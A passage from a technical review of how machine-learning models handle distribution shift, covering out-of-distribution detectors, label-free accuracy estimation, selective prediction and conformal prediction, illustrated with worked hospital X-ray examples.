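Li and colleagues object mainly to detectors based on classifiers. The Mahalanobis score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and scores such as MSP measure whether the network is uncertain about which of its training labels applies. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source than the training data. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, but these features may not separate those classes from anything else.

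In one demonstration, a network trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 classified them with 95 per cent accuracy. It was then tested on dogs. Telling a cat from an aeroplane or a truck doesn't require the details that distinguish cats from dogs, and the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another small network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with much the same confidence as real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

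Familiar inputs can also leave a network undecided. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class, and when Li and colleagues compared these with foreign images, scores based on indecision had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks and three foreign collections, MSP missed an average of 66.5 per cent of foreign images at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. At the hospital with 100 foreign X-rays, a detector with these rates would find about 34 of them and raise 495 false alarms.

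Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the problem lies in the features. They took features from four ImageNet networks and trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate familiar from foreign images. Unlike a real detector, the oracle had labelled examples of both, but it still could not cleanly separate new images from the hardest collection. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as an error that no detector using those features could remove. A non-linear classifier might do a little better, so this gap is only an estimate of the unavoidable error.

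Real detectors performed much worse than the oracle, largely because most features are irrelevant to any particular comparison. Using the foreign images to choose which directions in feature space to keep raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one foreign collection made detection worse on others, so a developer would have to know in advance what kind of input to expect. The problem shrank only slowly as models got larger. Even a very large model pre-trained on internet data had more than 5 points of error that the oracle could not remove.

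Li and colleagues also tested several remedies. Ensembles and Bayesian methods rely on disagreement between possible settings of the weights. This disagreement shrinks as familiar training data accumulate, and in their experiment detection got worse as it shrank. Outlier exposure trains a network to give equal probabilities to all classes on images from outside those classes. It improved the detection of most new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on pictures of known classes that were altered or came from a different source. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for inputs similar to the examples used to train that class. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", detected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

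Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 tests on several kinds of data. A classifier with labelled examples of both sources had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such labels closed the gap. The paper also shows that a bad result can come from a faulty test. On a collection of scanned documents, one detector had an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than guessing. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, but they were in the training data, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

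### Distant inputs and the conditions for detection

The best reply to this critique is that detectors work very well when unfamiliar inputs differ enough from the training data. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a detector based on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its AUROC was 0.842 for CIFAR-10 and 0.9997 for handwritten digits. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it missed 60 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images but only 0.01 per cent of the digits. A hospital could probably rely on such a detector to catch a holiday photograph sent to its X-ray network by mistake, but not an X-ray of a disease absent from the training data.

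*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* gives mathematical conditions under which a reliable detector can be learned from familiar examples alone. Learning one can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Suppose every unfamiliar input is the same image, which could be any image that the source of the training data never produces. To be sure of catching it, a detector would have to flag every image that isn't in the training data, including almost all new images from the same source.

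Detection is learnable if every foreign input is more than a known distance τ from the support, the region that familiar inputs come from. The detector accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training input and flags it otherwise. It never accepts a foreign input, and false alarms become rarer as training inputs fill the support. If the size of the support also has a known limit, one can calculate in advance how many training inputs are enough. Similar results hold for sources that are closer together but don't overlap, if the density of one varies smoothly, within known limits.

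These theorems are compatible with Li and colleagues' results. The dog and cat images were different, but they were not far apart in the features of a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Measuring distance between pixels would keep them apart, but covering all possible cat pictures with small regions could then require an impossibly large number of training images.

### Unfamiliar inputs with correct answers

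Detecting unfamiliar inputs, even perfectly, is not the same as detecting errors. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks to classify ten kinds of target in simulated radar images with heavy random noise added. About 1 per cent of such images exceed the threshold of their nearest-neighbour detector. The table shows the results for one of the four networks they examined most closely. All figures are percentages except the number of images.

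| Test images | Number | Flagged | Accuracy on accepted images | Accuracy on flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 10,000 | 1.3 | 94.0 | 69.2 |
| Simulated, without noise | 1,345 | 92.0 | 83.2 | 91.7 |
| Real, from similar angles | 1,345 | 30.3 | 84.7 | 68.6 |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 114 | 88.6 | 61.5 | 68.3 |

Without the noise, the simulated images were unlike the training data but still easy to classify. A system that declined to answer for every flagged image would have discarded about 1,135 right answers to avoid 103 wrong ones. Far fewer of the real images from similar angles were flagged, yet the network was less accurate on them.

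The flags helped identify errors on the real images from similar angles, where all four networks were 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate on flagged images than on accepted ones. On the steeper images, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate, but the sample was small, with 114 images of two kinds of target. The detector also flagged every image in two other sets, photographs of small objects and pure noise, for which none of the ten labels could be right.

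*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) measured how closely a network's loss follows the Mahalanobis distance in nine tasks. The rank correlation was always positive, but it ranged from 0.08 for predicting the power of a ship's engine to 0.49 for a task with photographs of faces. A large distance is therefore some evidence of error, but it is often weak. A network can also get familiar inputs wrong, such as a blurred X-ray from the hospital that supplied its training data.

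### What to do with a flag

The best response depends on why the input is unfamiliar. If it belongs to a new class, the network has no correct answer, so the system should decline to answer or pass the input to a person. If it shows a known class in a new style, the network's answer may well be right, and Li and colleagues argue that users often want networks to handle such inputs rather than flag them. Flagging an input as unfamiliar doesn't distinguish between these cases.

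TrustMix replaces the choice between accepting and declining with a gradual transition. The user chooses a fallback, a prediction to use when the network's own is no longer trustworthy, and the system mixes the two:

p(y|x) = w(x) × p_network(y|x) + (1 − w(x)) × p_fallback(y|x)

The weight is w(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(g(D(x)))), where D(x) is a Mahalanobis distance and g is a very small network. All of g's weights are positive, so g never falls as the distance grows, and w approaches zero for extremely unusual inputs. In classification, TrustMix mixes the class scores rather than the probabilities.

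Suppose a network estimates that the person in a distorted photograph is 80 years old, with a standard deviation of 5 years. If the fallback has a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 20, and the network's prediction has a weight w of 0.25, the mixed estimate is about 46 years. Its standard deviation is about 26, larger than either of the other two because their means are far apart.

Fitting g requires only held-out familiar pairs. Some of these pairs are more unusual than others, and the fit lowers the weight at distances where the network's predictions are worse. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the most unusual familiar pairs, performance on unfamiliar data usually suffered much more than when they removed the same number at random.

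On artificially distorted photographs of faces, TrustMix reduced the median loss from 8.36 to 1.57. A simpler method that used the same distance only to widen the stated uncertainty reduced it to 2.12. TrustMix also did well on calibration. For one ImageNet classifier, the expected calibration error on distorted images was 0.028 without correction, 0.101 with temperature scaling and 0.021 with TrustMix. But TrustMix did not consistently reduce the loss of image classifiers on distorted images.

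The default fallback is based on the average and spread of the network's predictions on its training data. It is similar to the constant towards which Kang and colleagues' networks drifted, and would be just as misleading for the Mount Sinai network in Indiana. A user who knew the local pneumonia rate could choose a better fallback. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a poor fallback can make predictions worse.

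TrustMix also has the weaknesses of its distance score. If a dog has nearly the same features as a cat, the distance is small and the wrong answer "cat" keeps most of its weight. The fallback may also replace a correct answer when an image is unfamiliar but easy to classify, like the radar images without noise.

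## Estimating accuracy on new data with few or no labels

A hospital may want to know how often its network will be right on next month's X-rays before anyone has labelled them. One simple estimate is the network's average confidence on the new images, but this requires the confidence scores to be calibrated on those images, and they often aren't. Other estimates depend less on calibration. Some use the network's confidence differently, and others compare its answers with those of other networks.

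### Counting confident answers

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a network is right on 9,000 of 10,000 labelled validation images from the old source, or 90 per cent. The developer finds the level that the network's confidence exceeds on exactly 9,000 of these images, say 0.82. If its confidence then exceeds 0.82 on 7,400 of 10,000 unlabelled images from the new source, its estimated accuracy on that source is 74 per cent.

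The 9,000 confident answers are not the same as the 9,000 right ones. If 500 of the confident answers are wrong, 500 of the others must be right. In general,

estimate − true accuracy = share confident but wrong − share unconfident but right

The threshold makes the share of confident answers that are wrong equal to the share of less confident answers that are right, both counted as fractions of all the validation images. These shares may differ on the new images. If 900 of the 7,400 confident answers are wrong and 400 of the other answers are right, the true accuracy is 69 per cent and the estimate of 74 per cent is 5 points too high. The estimate becomes too high if the network grows more confident in its mistakes on the new data, whereas uniform overconfidence only raises the threshold and leaves the estimate unaffected.

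On natural variations of ImageNet, Garg and colleagues' accuracy estimates were off by 0.8 points on average. The errors were much larger when the images showed unfamiliar subtypes of the known classes, such as new breeds of dog.

### Agreement between networks

Two networks' agreement is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, so measuring it requires no labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted the agreement of many pairs of networks on old data against their agreement on new data. Where the networks' accuracies fell on a line, as in Miller and colleagues' plots, the agreements did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreements and use it to predict accuracy on the new data.

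For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line on Miller and colleagues' converted scale was

new = 0.870 × old − 0.239

An accuracy of 95 per cent on the old images converts to 1.645. The line fitted without labels maps this to 1.192, which converts back to 88.3 per cent. The line fitted to the actual accuracies gives 87.4 per cent, about one point lower.

The full method also uses each network's agreement with the others, and needs at least three networks. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of this method and two methods based on confidence.

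| New data | Agreement-on-the-line | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 1.11 | 1.21 | 4.51 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 4.47 |
| Satellite images, later years | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.89 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 |

In the first three rows, the agreements lay almost exactly on a line (R² of at least 0.995). For the tissue slides and wildlife photographs, R² was only 0.23 and 0.42. A developer could have seen from these low values, without labels, that the estimates were doubtful, whereas ATC has no comparable warning sign.

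A developer with only one network can save copies of it at different stages of training and compare their predictions. Accuracy estimates made this way were off by 2.2 percentage points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test and 3.6 on the rebuilt ImageNet test. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) extended the method to large pre-trained models. Their estimates were within a few points of the true accuracy, including on question answering.

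It is unclear why the two lines match. Baek and colleagues found that they match for neural networks but not for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests. The method also works only if networks disagree more on the new data when their accuracy falls. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), agreement can instead rise while the predictions are consistently wrong.

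### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that labelled old data and unlabelled new data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if they also determine P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, at the new source. Without further assumptions, the data don't determine P(y|x) there, because the same inputs are compatible with different labels.

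Suppose the old hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them with pneumonia. A certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 450 of the sick patients and 150 of the healthy ones, and the network predicts pneumonia whenever it detects the shadow. It is right for 450 sick and 350 healthy patients, 80 per cent of the total. At a new hospital, 360 of 1,000 unlabelled X-rays show the shadow.

If this is covariate shift, a patient with the shadow still has a 75 per cent chance of pneumonia, and a patient without it still has an 87.5 per cent chance of being healthy. The network is right about 270 + 560 = 830 patients, or 83 per cent. If it is label shift, the shadow still appears in 90 per cent of sick patients and 30 per cent of healthy ones, which gives 360 shadows only if 100 patients are sick. The network is right about 90 + 630 = 720 patients, or 72 per cent. The X-rays and the network's answers are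 the same in both cases, so we can't determine from them alone whether the accuracy is 83 or 72 per cent.

This also limits the check on agreement. If the new hospital defined pneumonia differently, every network would give the same answers as before and the agreements would stay on the same line, but accuracy would change. So although agreement-on-the-line has held for many data sets, the plot can't prove that it holds for a new one.

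Importance weighting estimates accuracy from the old labelled pairs, giving more weight to those that resemble the new inputs. Like most such methods, it assumes that P(y|x) hasn't changed, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). *Confidence-based monitoring* (Kivimäki, 2025) reports that a related method gave the best estimates in tests on more than 900 combinations of models and US census data, but that it has no guarantee if P(y|x) changes or if new inputs fall outside the old support.

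A developer who knows what will change can also simulate it. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) used generated versions of chest X-rays to imitate changes such as a different scanner, then measured classifiers' performance on them. For changes of scanner, the simulated and real changes in performance had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional image alteration. The method covers only changes that someone thinks to simulate.

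### A larger comparison

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten label-free methods on 29 data sets with 1,444 trained models. For each data set, they calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies. A correlation of 1 means the method ranked the models correctly. They counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7. "Agreement" in the table is the method of Baek and colleagues.

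| Data set | What changed | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial corruption | 0.933 | 0.933 | 4 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.970 | 0.932 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Rebuilt test set | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| iWildCam | Camera locations | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
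| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Only women who are ill | 0.052 | −0.530 | 1 |

At least half of the methods were effective on only 8 of the 29 data sets. The average over all ten methods ranged from 0.746 for CIFAR-10-C to −0.248 for CheXpert. One method lowered many of these averages because it ranked models backwards on most data sets.

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on artificial corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts, yet in their own results several methods worked very well on the new backgrounds and the rebuilt ImageNet test. Spurious correlations seem to explain the worst failures better. In CelebA's training photographs, most blond people are women, so networks learn to classify blond men as "not blond" with high confidence, and ATC counts these wrong answers as right. On single categories of the PACS images, which have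 no such strong correlation, the average over five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79, so small group size alone does not explain the failures.

On Camelyon17 and CheXpert, a few methods other than ATC and agreement ranked the models well, but a developer would need labels to find out which ones to use.

Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors, so a method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points could still score 1. But a good ranking is enough for a hospital that only has to choose a model. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) ranks six chest X-ray models for use at a new hospital. For each model, the method groups the new images by predicted probability of pneumonia. It then trains a simple classifier to separate each group from known pneumonia cases, assuming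 the whole group is healthy, and another to separate it from known healthy cases, assuming the whole group is sick. If one assumption works much better than the other, the group probably contains mostly one class, which suggests that the model sorts the images well.

For models whose last part was trained on labels from the old hospital, the new method's rank correlation was 0.943 in all three tests. With six models, this means one pair of neighbours was in the wrong order. Ranking the models by their scores at the old hospital gave 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829, so the new method helps little when old labels are plentiful. In the test with the NIH images, with only 100 held-out labels, the new method averaged 0.911, against 0.749 for the old scores. All three tests concerned pneumonia and the same new hospital.

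### Language models

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) estimated the accuracy of nine language models with 3 to 20 billion weights on unfamiliar science and mathematics benchmarks. For each token of an answer, they calculated the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. A small classifier used summary statistics of these entropies to estimate the probability that the answer was right, and they averaged these probabilities over each benchmark to estimate the model's accuracy.

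With labels from one easy and one very hard benchmark, the accuracy estimates for the other eight were off by an average of 3 points for the best-predicted model and 15 for the worst. With labels from two benchmarks of medium difficulty, the average error ranged from 9 to 19 points across models. ATC was at least as good overall, with a median error of about 8 points when applied to the highest entropy in each answer. The choice of labelled benchmarks mattered more than the choice of classifier. Some estimates for whole benchmarks were accurate because the classifier's errors cancelled out, even though it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

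Performance in open-ended conversations was harder to predict. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used another language model's ratings as labels and predicted the average rating for each of 11 kinds of request. The predictions followed the ratings closely for four of the nine models (correlations of 0.79 to 0.91) but had no reliable relation to them for the other five. Success on the science questions did not predict success on conversations.

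*Operadic consistency* (2026) estimated accuracy from how consistent a model's answers to multi-step questions were. It fitted a line to eleven models with known accuracy and predicted a twelfth model's accuracy to within about 3 points. But the eleven accuracies were measured on the same questions, so anyone who still had the correct answers could have graded the twelfth model directly.

Agreement alone can be a badly misleading guide to a language model's accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined runs in which GPT-4.1 answered each question in a graduate-level science set 50 times. On average, 89 per cent of the answers to a question agreed with the most common one, but that answer was right only 48 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model by late 2026, so these figures may not apply to current ones. Comparing different models may not solve the problem, because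 *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they often give the same wrong answer, and more accurate models do so more often.

### Labelling a small sample

If someone can find the correct answers, a small labelled audit avoids most of these problems. The hospital draws 200 of the new X-rays at random, has a radiologist label them and counts the network's right answers. With 170 right, the estimated accuracy is 85 per cent, and the usual 95 per cent margin is

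1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't rely on a normal approximation, gives a margin of almost 10. Neither calculation requires any assumption about how the new source differs from the old one. The sample does have to be random, and the labels have to be correct. The margin shrinks slowly, so reducing it from 5 points to 2.5 takes 800 labels.

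Labeling 200 X-rays at three minutes each would take a radiologist ten hours. That is manageable for one hospital before it starts using a network, but a company checking 50 hospitals every month would need 10,000 labels a month. Larrea and colleagues point out that radiologists' time is often unavailable where resources are scarce. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* covers other cases, in which labels are missing or arrive late. For example, a bank may have to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan. Label-free estimates are most useful in such cases, and for deciding which hospital to audit first.

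A developer can also combine the two approaches. Prediction-powered inference, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) credits to Angelopoulos and colleagues, uses the labelled sample to correct a cheap estimate for the whole batch. In its simplest form,

estimate = average cheap score on the unlabelled inputs + average of (label − cheap score) on the labelled sample

Suppose a language model grades 9,800 answers and marks 88 per cent as right. People grade another 200 and mark 170 (85 per cent) as right. The model marks 178 (89 per cent) of the same 200 as right, passing 10 wrong answers and failing 2 right ones. It therefore overestimates accuracy by 4 points on this sample. Subtracting 4 from 88 gives an estimate of 84 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Getting the same margin from human grades alone would take more than 400 labels. The model's bias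 doesn't bias the estimate, provided that both sets of answers are random samples from the same source, but the method saves few labels if the model often misgrades individual answers.

In tests of a search system, *PRECISE* (2026) obtained narrower margins of error by adding machine judgements to as few as 30 human labels. Using 3,000 unlabelled queries worked nearly as well as 60,000. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) further reduced the number of labels needed by choosing which inputs to label, and corrected for the sample no longer being uniformly random.

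A small audit gives very little information about accuracy on small groups. If a certain lung condition affects 5 per cent of patients, a sample of 200 will include about ten of them. If the network gets six of those ten right, its accuracy for the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 85 per cent. For a group that makes up 1 per cent of patients, there is a 13 per cent chance that the sample includes none. In Indiana, where about one X-ray in a hundred showed pneumonia, 200 random images would include about two patients with the disease, so an audit could find 99 per cent accuracy for a network that never detects it.

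The hospital can label extra images from groups it is worried about, then weight the results by each group's share of patients. It can't do this for groups nobody has identified, like those Salaudeen and colleagues found only by comparing thousands of models on labeled data.

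## Guarantees from abstaining or giving a set of answers

No method can estimate accuracy at a new source without assuming something about how it relates to the old one. A mathematical bound can at least turn the assumption into a separate term. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a standard bound of this kind for classifiers with two labels. Let H be the class of rules that the learner can choose from. For every rule h in H,

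new error of h ≤ old error of h + D + λ

A held-out test measures the old error. D is a distance between the two sources of inputs. For any two rules in H, the rate at which they disagree with each other may differ between old and new inputs, and D is the largest such difference over all pairs. Estimating D takes no labels, though the full theorem adds a margin because the samples are finite. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error (old plus new) that any single rule in H achieves.

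To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. On new inputs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher on new inputs than on old ones, and on old inputs they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound. If the error on old inputs is 8 per cent, D is 5 per cent and λ is 4 per cent, the error on new inputs is at most 17 per cent.

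For deep networks the bound is usually useless, because D gets larger as the class gets more flexible. If a class can fit any labels on a sample, it contains two networks that agree on every old image in the sample and disagree on every new one. The estimate of D is then 1, so the bound rules nothing out, because an error rate can never exceed 1.

Even for simple rules, λ can be impossible to determine without new labels. Suppose a blood test gives whole numbers from 0 to 1,999, and H contains the rules that call a patient sick if the number is below some cut-off. The old hospital's 1,000 patients have the odd numbers, one each, and are all healthy. The new hospital's 1,000 patients have the even numbers, one each. Two cut-off rules disagree only about patients between their cut-offs, and any such range contains nearly the same share of both groups, so D is 0.001. If the new patients are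 all healthy too, the rule that calls nobody sick is always right and λ is 0. If they are all sick, no cut-off works at both hospitals and λ is 0.999. The old labels and the test results are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which value of λ is correct.

This example is adapted from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010). It also satisfies covariate shift, because no number occurs at both hospitals, so the same rule can link numbers to labels at both. The paper proves that a small D and covariate shift together do not guarantee a low new error for any learning method. For every method, there is a case in which its new error is at least 50 per cent with a probability of at least one half.

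### Declining to answer

A system can avoid some errors by declining to answer. In selective prediction, the network answers only if its confidence is above a threshold. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues trace the idea to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error on the remaining answers. The table shows made-up results for 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals.

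| Confidence required | Answered, old hospital | Error on answers (%) | Answered, new hospital | Error on answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 18 |
| 0.70 | 900 | 7 | 850 | 14 |
| 0.80 | 800 | 5 | 700 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 600 | 2 | 500 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 1 | 250 | 8 |

Suppose the developer uses the old hospital's results to pick a threshold of 0.90. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the 600 answers and corrected for the choice among five thresholds, guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the true error on answered images from that hospital is below about 8.2 per cent. At the new hospital the threshold still helps, but the error is 10 per cent, which is above the guaranteed limit and five times the 2 per cent measured at the old hospital. No threshold in the table would bring the new hospital's error down to 2 per cent.

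### Conformal prediction

Instead of declining, a system can give several answers and guarantee how often the right one is among them. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction for this purpose in the 1990s. For a guarantee of 90 per cent, a common version works like this:

1. Take 999 labelled pairs that the network did not train on, called calibration pairs. Give each a score that is high if the label fits the network's output badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label.
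2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new input, calculate the score of every possible label, and output all labels that score no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the output contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For an X-ray with probabilities of 0.6 for pneumonia, 0.3 for heart failure and 0.1 for no disease, the output would be pneumonia and heart failure. If the network predicts a number, the score can be the size of its error, and the output is an interval around the prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the cut-off for n pairs and a permitted miss rate α as the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

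The proof adds the new input, with its unknown correct label, to the 999 calibration pairs. The output contains the correct label exactly when that label's score is among the 900 smallest of the 1,000. The proof's only assumption about the data is exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 1,000 pairs is equally probable. The new pair's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 900 smallest. Independent pairs from a single source are exchangeable. If the new X-ray comes from a different hospital, its score may tend to be among the largest, and the 90 per cent guarantee no longer follows.

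The network doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated. A bad network produces large sets, but they still contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time.

In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of outputs that contain the correct answer, and the guarantee applies only to average coverage over all inputs. A 90 per cent guarantee can therefore hold even if coverage is 95 per cent for nine-tenths of the patients and 45 per cent for the rest. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that nobody can guarantee coverage separately for practically every input without assumptions about the data. For numerical predictions, such a guarantee would require intervals that are infinitely long on average. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration pairs, a particular set usually gives coverage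 between 88 and 92 per cent.

### Reweighting the calibration pairs

Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration pairs that resemble the new inputs. The weight of an input is the ratio w(x) = P_use(x)/P_train(x), and pair i receives the share

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

where x is the new input. The new input's own share counts as an infinitely high score, since its true score is unknown. The cut-off is the lowest score at which the shares of all scores up to that point add up to at least 90 per cent. If the weights are correct and P(y|x) has not changed, coverage is again at least 90 per cent.

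They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, using a linear model and 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2 per cent of the unaltered test data. When they resampled the test data to favour certain inputs, coverage fell to 82.2 per cent. Weighting by the true ratio raised it to 90.8 per cent. In practice the ratio is unknown, but one can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and weight each input by p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the input is new. These weights gave 91.0 per cent coverage.

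Each input in that test had only five numbers, and large weights can make the output uninformative. Suppose lateral X-rays make up one in a thousand calibration images and one in five images in use, and that the 999 calibration pairs include one lateral view. That view gets a weight of 200, and every frontal view gets about 0.8. A new lateral view also gets a weight of 200, which is 200/1,199 of the total weight, or 17 per cent. The calibration scores account for only the other 83 per cent, so no finite cut-off can reach 90 per cent and the output has to contain every label. By a rule of thumb that Tibshirani and colleagues use, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), the 999 pairs are equivalent to only about 25 equally weighted ones.

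The method requires new inputs to lie within the support of the training data, as *KMM-CP* (2026) notes. Reweighting can also do harm if the labelling rule has changed. Ben-David and colleagues construct two cases with the same inputs. Training on reweighted pairs cuts the error on new data from 100 per cent to almost zero in one case and raises it from almost zero to 100 per cent in the other.

### Coverage for language models

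Weights are especially hard to estimate for text. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) consider it infeasible to estimate the ratio directly from prompts. They first convert each prompt into a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning, then train a classifier on these lists to tell old prompts from new ones. A new prompt can still get such a large weight that the output contains every answer, so they replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight among the calibration prompts.

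On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, Lin and colleagues report more reliable coverage than the standard method gives, especially when the subjects differ greatly. The replacement makes the sets useful but weakens the guarantee. The exact guarantee for weighted conformal prediction required the new prompt's own weight, whereas the revised method has only a bound on coverage, which depends on how well the representations and weights capture the change.

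Coverage can also fall sharply when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the softmax temperature and the numerical precision of the stored weights. They fixed the settings for use at temperature 0.5 and 4-bit weights, and calibrated eight small models under each of twelve combinations of settings. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, average coverage was 90.2 per cent when the calibration settings matched those used later and 63.9 per cent when they didn't. With the worst choice of calibration settings, it was 50.8 per cent.

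For example, suppose there are two possible answers, and the wrong one's score is 2 higher than the right one's. At a temperature of 2, the right answer has a probability of 0.27, but at 0.5 it has only 0.02. A cut-off of 0.2 would include the right answer at the first temperature but exclude it at the second. The calibration scores and the new score are computed differently, so they are no longer exchangeable.

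The size of the effect varied widely between models and benchmarks, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target. Doula and Mühlhäuser describe a simple remedy for anyone who can list the possible settings in advance, which is to calibrate separately for each one and use the highest cut-off. This guarantees 90 per cent coverage under every listed setting, but makes the sets of answers larger. The models tested had at most about 7 billion weights, so the figures may not carry over to the leading models, but the same assumption would still be broken.

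### Adjusting as correct answers arrive

If the correct answer becomes known soon after each prediction, a system can correct its coverage without knowing what changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start with a permitted miss rate α₁ of 0.1 and update it after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (0.1 − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the output left out the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With their step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers α by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss. If more than one output in ten is a miss, α falls and the sets grow. Once α is below zero, the set contains every possible answer, so a miss is impossible.

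Because α can't drift far in either direction, the miss rate must approach 10 per cent in the long run. Over the first T predictions, it differs from 10 per cent by at most 0.905/(0.005 × T), which is 1.8 percentage points for 10,000 predictions. This holds for any sequence of data, even if the data aren't exchangeable, and however large the shift is.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility, the square of the daily price change. With a fixed α, the intervals failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the updates, coverage over two-year periods stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. The method did well on all twelve stocks they examined, although they chose the four in their main comparison because the fixed version clearly failed on them.

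A long-run average guarantees little about any particular day. A system could meet a 90% target by listing every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answers the tenth time. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods without requiring the size of the shift in advance. Both methods suit price or weather forecasts better than X-ray diagnosis, because confirming a diagnosis may take weeks or never happen.

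### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues allow the new inputs to come from anywhere, even from an adversary. A confidence threshold fails in this setting, because someone who finds one input that the model gets wrong with high confidence can submit it repeatedly. Their learner therefore receives unlabelled new inputs along with the labelled training examples. It outputs a classifier h and a region in which h answers. They call this PQ learning, after the old distribution P and the new distribution Q.

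The guarantee limits how many new inputs h answers wrongly and how many old inputs it declines. It can't limit how many new inputs h declines, because declining all of them may be the only safe choice if they are all unlike the old ones. However, the share of new inputs declined is at most the share of old inputs declined plus the total variation distance between the sources of the old and new inputs.

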